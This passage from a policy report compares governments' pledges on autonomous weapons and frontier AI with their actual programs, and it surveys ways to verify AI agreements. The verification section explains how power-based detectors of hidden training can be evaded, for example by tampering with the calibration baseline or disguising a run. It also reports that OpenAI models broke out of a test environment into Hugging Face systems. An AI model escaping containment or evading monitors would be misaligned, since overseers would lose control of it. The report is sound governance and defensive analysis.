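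The convention provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states renounced | Use and transfer | Development, production and stockpiling | Undecided |
| Military value | Low | High, in the view of Soviet planners | High, especially under jamming |
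| What outsiders can see | Eye injuries after an attack | Little, since the plants looked civilian | The weapon, but seldom what its software decided |
| Inspection | None | None | Undecided |

Neither treaty had inspections, so their absence cannot explain the difference. Military value explains much of it, since the lasers were not useful enough to justify cheating. The type of ban also matters, because an enemy's doctors will see the injuries if a state breaks a ban on use, while a state can break a ban on development in secret for years.

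Autonomous weapons combine the difficult features of both cases. Armies value them highly, and even a ban on use would be hard to police, because the victim of an attack usually can't tell whether an operator or a program chose the target. They are easier to investigate than the Soviet program in one respect, because manufacturers sell the drones and advertise what they can do, and Ukrainian technicians take captured ones apart.

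The Soviet case also helps explain the clean record of the thirteen governments. The Soviet Union lied because it had accepted a strict ban on something it wanted. No heavily armed state has yet accepted such a ban on autonomous weapons, so none has needed to lie. A treaty with real limits would give them a reason to lie for the first time.

### The limits of thirteen cases

These countries are not a random sample of the 128 parties to the CCW. Most attract attention because they have large armies, large arms industries or outspoken diplomats. The sample omits South Korea, Poland and Australia, as well as dozens of governments that say little in the talks and buy what their allies sell. Because it includes only two non-builders, the comparison can show that a pledge does not distinguish them from builders, but it cannot measure how well any other statement would.

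Even if the thirteen governments had been chosen at random, finding no broken promises among them would be consistent with a sizable share of all governments having broken theirs. If a share *p* of governments had broken their word, the chance of finding none among thirteen would be (1 − *p*)¹³, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 21 percent. This assumes that outsiders catch every breach. If they caught one in three, *p* could be as high as 62 percent.

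Classified programs make the lower detection rate more realistic. An analyst who compared Soviet statements with public evidence in 1975 would have found either that the statements matched the program or that there was too little evidence to judge. An analyst today could reach the same result for a missile that has a classified target-selection mode but that its owner describes as remotely operated.

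Differences in openness also distort the comparison. Britain and France look evasive partly because their own legislators published definitions that the governments disliked. No comparable body in China or Russia has published a rival definition. Israel's position looks consistent partly because its delegates say very little that can be compared with its weapons.

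## What governments have promised on frontier AI and what they did next

Since 2023 governments have made promises about frontier AI at four international summits and in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. These promises concern software, which can't be counted as weapons can, so the best evidence of what governments did next is their budgets, laws, official tests of new models and orders to speed up AI. AI companies also made pledges at some of these summits, but the table leaves them out because a company keeping its pledge doesn't show that its government kept its own.

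| Promise | Operative words or content | Who stayed out | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Russia | Words and program agree |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Shared thresholds for "severe risks" | China, Russia | Words and program conflict, on a softly worded promise |
| Paris statement, 2025 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | United States, Britain | Words and program agree |
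| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | No leading AI power | Words and program agree |
| US–China statement, Lima, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | – | Agree for the United States, too thin for China |
| US–China announcement, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | – | Dialogue probably kept, channel too thin |
| US–China talks, November 2026 | Humans in military AI decisions, by the American account | – | Evidence too thin |

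None of these texts is legally binding or commits a government to slowing AI development, so governments that order it sped up are not breaking a promise. President Trump signed such an order in January 2025, days after Britain published a plan to spread AI through its economy. China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan that August. NSPM-11 later ordered faster AI development for the American military.

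### Bletchley and the testing institutes

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* makes its main demand of companies, which it says have a strong responsibility to make powerful systems safe through testing and other measures. The governments resolved to support research on the risks and to develop their own policies, while recognizing that "our approaches may differ".

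The next day, ten of the countries and the EU went further and agreed with leading AI companies that it was important to work together to test new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not part of this group.

Britain followed up fastest on the Bletchley Declaration, turning an existing taskforce with £100 million in funding into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body set up to test frontier models. But Britain had announced that money in April 2023, months before the summit, so the institute is weak evidence that the declaration changed British plans. The institute had no legal power to demand access to models, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let it test theirs before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic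 and OpenAI before their release.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work to focus on crime and national security. Britain did not break the promise by renaming it, since the institute continued to test for the dangers governments had stressed at Bletchley.

The American record is more uneven. Two days before Bletchley, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress then gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, much less than Britain gave its own. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute had only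 ever worked with companies by agreement, and it kept its job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

China has a form of compulsory review, which Britain and the United States lacked. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. The assessment deals largely with forbidden content, including political content, and much less with the dangers discussed at Bletchley. In September 2024, China also published a framework for AI risks, including loss of control.

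The promise to support research produced the clearest result. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel published an interim version in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. This promise was probably easier to keep because the report cost governments little and did not oblige them to act on its findings.

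Laws came more slowly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. In July 2024 Britain's new government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. This domestic promise was firmer than anything Britain had signed at its own summit, but the government had published no bill by the end of 2025.

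### Seoul's missing thresholds

The governments met again in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Eight of the thirteen governments whose weapons programs this report compares above agreed to it, including India, Israel and Turkey. China sent a delegation to the ministers' session but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

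The ministers in Seoul made the most specific promise of the four summits, which was to work out together when a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes two of their examples, a model that helps "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons and one that can "evade human oversight".

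To set a risk threshold, governments would have to turn those examples into a test. They might agree, for instance, that a model exceeds the threshold if it lets people with ordinary scientific training complete steps toward a weapon that they could not complete without it. They would also have to agree on how to measure this and what a developer must do when a model exceeds the threshold.

Accounts differ on how much the ministers promised. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that they committed to agreeing on the thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions only "developing proposals" over the coming months. The ministers said they aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

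The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, held a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. That November, the testing institutes met in San Francisco and issued a joint statement on how to assess risks. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold for severe risk.

Several laws do set thresholds, but these are based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds determine which developers have to follow the rules. They don't measure whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, because two models trained with the same amount of computing can have quite different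 abilities and safeguards. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, mostly lets companies set their own risk limits.

Of the four findings, "words and program conflict" best describes the case of the thresholds, since anyone who took the ministers literally would have expected joint proposals by early 2025. The conflict is mild because the ministers had stated an ambition and given the task to all 27 countries together, so no single government clearly failed. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the deadline and had little interest in the project, but the other governments could have published proposals without it.

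The governments kept a smaller promise from the same summit. China Daily (2024) reported that ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to launch a network for AI safety science. The institutes launched it at the San Francisco meeting. Germany and Italy had made the promise but were not founding members, while Kenya joined without having made it. The members have since tested models together. Joint testing doesn't require a government to give anything up, but a shared threshold might one day require it to stop one of its own companies from releasing a model.

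### How researchers score compliance

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto runs the best-known attempt to measure whether governments keep summit promises. After each summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, the Research Group selects a sample of the leaders' commitments. Volunteers collect evidence of what each member and the EU did about them before the next summit. Each gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The Research Group averages the scores and converts the average *s* to a percentage with the formula 50 × (*s* + 1).

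If four of the eight members comply fully, three partly and one not at all, the average is 3/8 and the published score is about 69 percent. If all eight start work and none finishes, the score is 50 percent, the same as if four complied fully and four did nothing. The thresholds promised in Seoul would probably score about 50 percent, which would make the promise look half kept even though it has produced no result.

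The method also has the problem that Downs and his colleagues described, because a government gets the same +1 for an easy promise as for a hard one. At their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders promised a roadmap to help smaller companies adopt AI. A perfect score on that commitment would mean that governments had encouraged the use of AI, which they wanted to do anyway. The scores are most useful for comparing members on the same promise, because its difficulty is at least similar for all of them.

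### Refusing in Paris and signing in New Delhi

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. They called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", but more of the statement was about access, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Britain had almost the opposite complaint, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security.

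In the weapons talks, a state's refusal usually revealed more than an endorsement did. On frontier AI, the American refusal to sign was a good guide to policy, because the administration went on to oppose international rules on AI and to challenge AI laws passed by American states. Britain's refusal to sign is harder to interpret. Some critics suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, but the British government denied this. Britain had the largest government testing institute in the world, but a ranking of states by their signatures would have placed it behind many countries that had never tested a frontier model.

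Ten days before the summit, France, the host, announced an evaluation institute that coordinates existing public bodies and is not a new agency. At the summit, France promoted €109 billion in planned AI investments, mostly private money for data centers. This was consistent with the summit statement, which did not promise to limit the industry. Governments kept at least one concrete promise from Paris when the International Energy Agency opened an observatory on AI's energy use two months later.

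The United States signed the next summit's declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with Britain, China and more than 80 other countries, although the US position had hardly changed. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". It could sign because the declaration described voluntary cooperation and left each country to decide what "secure, trustworthy and robust" meant. A government would have trouble breaking such a promise, so almost any program would receive the finding "words and program agree". Over four summits, more countries signed the declarations as the safety commitments in them weakened.

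### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, but China had not previously made it to the United States.

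Five weeks after the Lima meeting, the annual defense law made it American policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The United States therefore kept its promise, but doing so required nothing new. Congress had been working on the provision before the meeting, and the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already promised to keep a human in the loop.

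There is too little evidence to judge China's case, because China does not publish how its leaders would order a launch or what software would assist them. They probably don't want a machine to decide, since China's command is centralized, which is the same reasoning Kania applied to autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon reports that China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. A missile from the other side of the world takes about half an hour to arrive, and leaders who have only part of that time will depend more on software that interprets the warning. That could make the promise harder to keep in spirit, even if a person still gives the order.

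Lima is still a useful model in one respect. Both governments published the same words, so neither can later deny what it said or claim that the other agreed to more.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Officials from the two countries had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the September talks the countries' first AI dialogue, though they were the first only under Trump.

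Just before Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, Trump dismissed the idea of new rules. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described China's position differently that day. In its account, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and said that AI "must be kept under human control".

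Two days later both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and China's State Council wrote "in November 2026".

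The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's State Council continued to call it AI. The name is trivial, but outsiders can rarely check an American claim about what China accepted, and in this case China's own text does not support the claim.

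The United States and China promised to talk and to set up a channel, and they have probably held the talks. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He may have meant that the promised round had taken place or only that the dialogue now existed.

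The channel is harder to assess. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Without a definition, neither government can break the promise by staying silent. Kratsios limited the dialogue further, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Still, analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* considered the new working groups important because they could keep disputes from escalating. Both governments would benefit from a warning about a dangerous accident, so this is one of the few areas where even nonbinding statements could be believable.

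### Three accounts of one meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and officials gave three accounts of what they had said about AI.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails". This was a change of tone, because eight weeks earlier Trump had claimed that both countries wanted to leave AI alone. But he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day. The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are only a dialogue and a phone line.

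China's account appeared in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi proposed that the two countries cooperate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His proposal covered all AI and did not mention weapons. The article reports that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but it presents human control of AI as something Xi urged, not something they agreed.

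Bessent went much further the next day. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called an agreement on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it.

He also described the agreement in three ways that would have very different effects:

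- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." Read strictly, this would rule out China's anti-radar munitions and go further than the Pentagon's directive.
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A single munition that attacks a single radar is presumably not a major action, so both countries could keep such weapons.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Here only the launch matters. Any general who orders an attack satisfies the condition, even if the weapons choose every target afterward.

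If China endorsed either of the narrower versions, this would be another case of a promise defined so that it does not cover the program. There is no agreed text yet to compare with a program. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Xi could easily have agreed to a sentence so close to his own slogan, and governments often leave parts of a private meeting out of their published accounts. But past American claims about China are a reason for caution. After an earlier summit in May 2026, the White House said that the leaders had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control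 Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The claim that China had adopted the term "super intelligence" followed in September.

U.S. actions that week are better documented. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement and that American companies had to keep their lead. The restrictions do not contradict any known statement by the leaders. Because they put American chip sales at risk, they are stronger evidence of U.S. priorities than the interview is.

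Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments publish the same sentence about military AI afterward, as they did about nuclear weapons in Lima, outsiders will see which of Bessent's three versions China accepted.

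## What would make a national promise on frontier AI believable

If Trump and Xi publish a shared sentence on AI in Miami, outsiders will know what the two governments promised, but not whether either intends to keep it. Outsiders could judge this better if each government took steps that an insincere government would avoid. On frontier AI, the most convincing steps involve letting a rival see something, which governments rarely like to do.

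### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Frontier AI resembles autonomous weapons in ways that justify suspicion. Both are dual use, meaning they have civilian and military applications. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how this affects arms control. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Vaynman and Volpe's contrast between missile silos, which are easy to recognize, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data center is easy to recognize from outside, but as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what it is being used for. Governments can also define "frontier" or "control" as narrowly as some of them defined "fully autonomous".

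Rivalry gives states a reason to keep developing frontier AI. When asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*.

Restrained and unrestrained software can also look identical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by physical measurement because their warheads differed. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will behave dangerously.

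The differences matter just as much, and they do not all point the same way.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. A defense ministry can stop buying a munition on its own authority, but a government that promises safe frontier AI is mostly making a promise about how companies it does not own will behave. Such a promise deserves less weight than one about the government's own weapons unless a law backs it, in which case it may deserve more, because regulators have only a few companies to watch.

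Large data centers and scarce chips make promises about large training runs easier to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computation but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated verification "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same effort. Promises about research are harder to check than promises about large training runs because research needs relatively few chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

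A model that escapes its developers' control may harm their own country first, so their government has a selfish reason to keep a promise to prevent an escape. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed even the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate. Promises about accidents and loss of control therefore deserve more weight than promises about munitions, if leaders believe in the danger. Promises to slow down deserve less weight. Daley warns that if a lead in frontier AI could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to give its rivals even a warning.

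A state cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of an AI model, whereas it can destroy a stockpile of cluster munitions in front of witnesses, as Austria could. A promise to give up a finished model therefore deserves little weight, and monitors have to detect a forbidden model while it is still in training.

### Acts that a cheat would avoid

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown's CSET, applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its examples of tying hands include policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test models. Licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs. Lasting verification and accounting for chips in data centers are installment costs, and investment in interpretable models is a reducible cost.

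The weapons record casts doubt on the first group. The United States reversed its vote on autonomous weapons within a year and faced no visible penalty, so a vote commits a government only if somebody will punish a reversal. The other examples are stronger, although companies bear much of the cost of a licensing rule, and CSET warns that companies' interests may differ from their government's.

| Act | Cost to a sincere government | Cheap imitation |
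|---|---|---|
| Published budget for testing | Money, and rivals learn its priorities | A small institute without access to models |
| Domestic law with penalties | Slower companies, and a public repeal if it changes its mind | A law that relies on companies' own reports |
| Outside testing before release | Delays, and exposure of a model's weaknesses | Voluntary tests that cannot stop a release |
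| Incident reporting | Embarrassment, lawsuits and hints for attackers | Reports of trivial incidents |
| Compute declarations | Rivals learn how much computing it has | A list of data centers everyone knows about |
| Inspections | Exposure of commercial and military secrets | A guided tour |

A budget is the weakest of these signals because a government can afford a testing institute whatever its intentions. It is more informative when it pays for enough staff and computing power to test every major model, and when the funding continues after the summit that prompted it.

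A law is harder to imitate. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. But the act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not make a promise about those systems more believable. Self-reporting is another weakness. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, found that the EU, the United States and China all relied on self-reporting, and that it does not replace outside verification.

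Outside testing makes a promise more believable only if a bad result can delay a release. Even then, a test just before release may come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during in-house testing of their cybersecurity skills and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. A government that worries about loss of control would want safeguards in place before a company's own staff run a model at full capability.

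OpenAI disclosed that incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office. A government that shared bad news like this with a rival would gain credibility, since a government that cared only about its image would keep quiet. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed such a system to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Outsiders could later estimate how honest the reporting is from incidents that victims or journalists discover independently. If they find ten serious incidents and the government had already reported eight of them, it is probably reporting most of its incidents, but if it had reported only one, the reporting is mainly for show.

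In a compute declaration, a state tells other states how many advanced chips it has, where they are and which large training runs it will use them for. Legal sales records would miss smuggled chips, which is one reason CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) examined ways to verify a chip's location. A state that files a false declaration also risks exposure by a single defector or intercepted shipment. But a thorough check may require inspections, which can be dangerous even for an honest state.

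### When inspection reveals too much

Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents.

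They argue that, in arms control generally, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how these requirements can conflict.

Suppose that a government that cheats has a 20 percent chance of completing a forbidden model in a given period. Success would be worth 30 and the attempt costs 1, so cheating brings an average of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The government gets 10 from the deal, which it loses if it either succeeds or gets caught. If monitors catch an unfinished attempt with probability *τ*, its expected loss is

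(0.2 + 0.8*τ*) × 10.

This reaches 5 when *τ* is 37.5 percent, so monitoring at least that good deters cheating. If faster technology raises the chance of success to 30 percent and nothing else changes, cheating brings 8 and the required *τ* rises to about 71 percent.

Suppose also that monitoring good enough to catch more than half of all attempts would expose too many other secrets. In the slower case, the two governments can agree on any level of monitoring that catches between 37.5 and 50 percent of attempts. In the faster case, no level works, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. Better technology can help by revealing fewer secrets per inspection.

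Naval limits in the 1920s could be checked without intrusive inspections because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. Talks on air forces failed because a civilian aircraft factory could switch to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. Frontier AI resembles both cases. Satellites can detect a large data center as easily as spies could see a shipyard, but an inspector checking what it computes may also learn about a company's methods or a military's plans. That risk is smaller at a civilian data center than on a military base, unless intelligence agencies use the same chips.

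The INF Treaty is a more hopeful precedent. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The two sides settled on limited inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that showed little more than whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type.

Daley doubts that AI monitoring will stay so narrow. A rival can store power readings or chip records and analyze them years later with better AI, which might reveal how a laboratory schedules its experiments. An inspected state that expects this will offer less data, which leaves the other side less certain and more demanding. No instrument can determine how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. They left underground tests, the ones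 that required inspections, out of the treaty.

### What the verification proposals can do so far

Most recent proposals are for a computing equivalent of the missile sensor. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that operators' declarations of how they use chips are true, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use the human sources soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

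One way to protect secrets is to let the inspected state do the checking under conditions that prevent it from lying. Cryptography can let one party run agreed code on private data and prove the result to another that never sees the data, according to Lawfare. Harack and colleagues propose installing special verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center, checked by both states, where such computations could run. Two governments that routinely spy on each other would have to trust the equipment, and nobody has built such a system between rivals.

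*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a less demanding arrangement. A device records the time and a hash of all data entering or leaving a cluster. The hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not disclose the data. If questioned later, the operator has to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. This would expose undeclared work in that cluster, but it would not show whether the declared work was safe or whether another cluster existed.

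The most concrete demonstration is Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current while it did permitted work. Software learned the pattern of that current and flagged deviations from it, without access to the operator's code. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

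The test used a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. If the false alarm rate held for 10,000 separately monitored chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They might still pick out a large training run, since it would set off thousands of sensors together. Tampering with the baseline is a more serious problem. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration recordings made one form of hidden training completely invisible, and the system gave no sign that anything was wrong.

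A power meter on a whole building would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm in electricity use that large training runs produce as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second. Their method found at least 96 percent of unconcealed runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid a run from up to 73 percent of five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training experiments, that disguise required roughly two to nearly four times as much computing to reach the same result. The detection rates come from simulated power data, so the method still needs a trial in a real data center.

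Hidden sites are harder to check. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips themselves because a rogue data center may be difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but acknowledges that the figure rests on one analysis. It also doesn't settle how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or respond to a violation.

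A government can offer laws, outside tests, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, but it does not yet have a tested way to show a determined rival that no forbidden training is taking place.

### Rewriting a pledge of "human control"

In China's account of the September talks, which Stan quoted, Xi wanted AI to be "always under human control". Almost any government could make that pledge. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines how such goals can become concrete claims that another state could check. The questions in this table are a starting point, and the answers are illustrative.

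| Question | Original pledge | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI? | All AI | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who is bound? | Not stated | Companies and agencies, including the armed forces |
| What counts as control? | Not stated | Operators can halt the model within five minutes in agreed tests |
| When does it apply? | "Always" | Before any use, including inside the company |
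| Who checks? | Nobody | Testers whom both states accept |
| What happens after a breach? | Nothing | Fines, and the other state may suspend its obligations |

With those answers, the pledge could read:

*From January 2028, nobody under our jurisdiction, including our armed forces, will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without declaring the run 30 days in advance. Nobody will use the model outside a sealed test environment until jointly approved testers confirm that its operators can halt it within five minutes in every agreed trial. We will report any unauthorized action by such a model within 72 hours and allow inspectors to investigate it. Our law will fine violators up to 3 percent of annual revenue. If we refuse an inspection, the other party may suspend its obligations.*

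Outsiders could check parts of this immediately, such as whether the law exists and includes the armed forces. The tests would need a place where foreign testers could run a model but not steal it, such as the shared data center that Harack and colleagues propose. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests a related claim, that the model running on particular chips is one that has passed agreed evaluations. Amodo builds verification tools and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, so it stands to benefit from the idea.

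The threshold would make secret violations slow. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a hidden site with 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors would have that long to find it. But a violator could split the work among several sites, and better training methods could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. The two states would have to revise the threshold regularly, and each revision would be another chance to weaken it.

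The rewritten pledge is also narrower than the original. A model that operators can halt in a test might still deceive them, or do serious damage in four minutes. Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule reduces the danger. The original covers everything, but nobody could show that a government had broken it.

Governments would probably object to parts of the new text, and their objections would be informative. A government that accepts everything except the words "including our armed forces" has shown that it wants its military exempt. A refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret, as American officials discovered in Iraq. The government may be protecting unrelated secrets, so the other side could offer something less intrusive, such as a power meter outside the building. If the government refuses that too, secrecy becomes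 a less convincing explanation.
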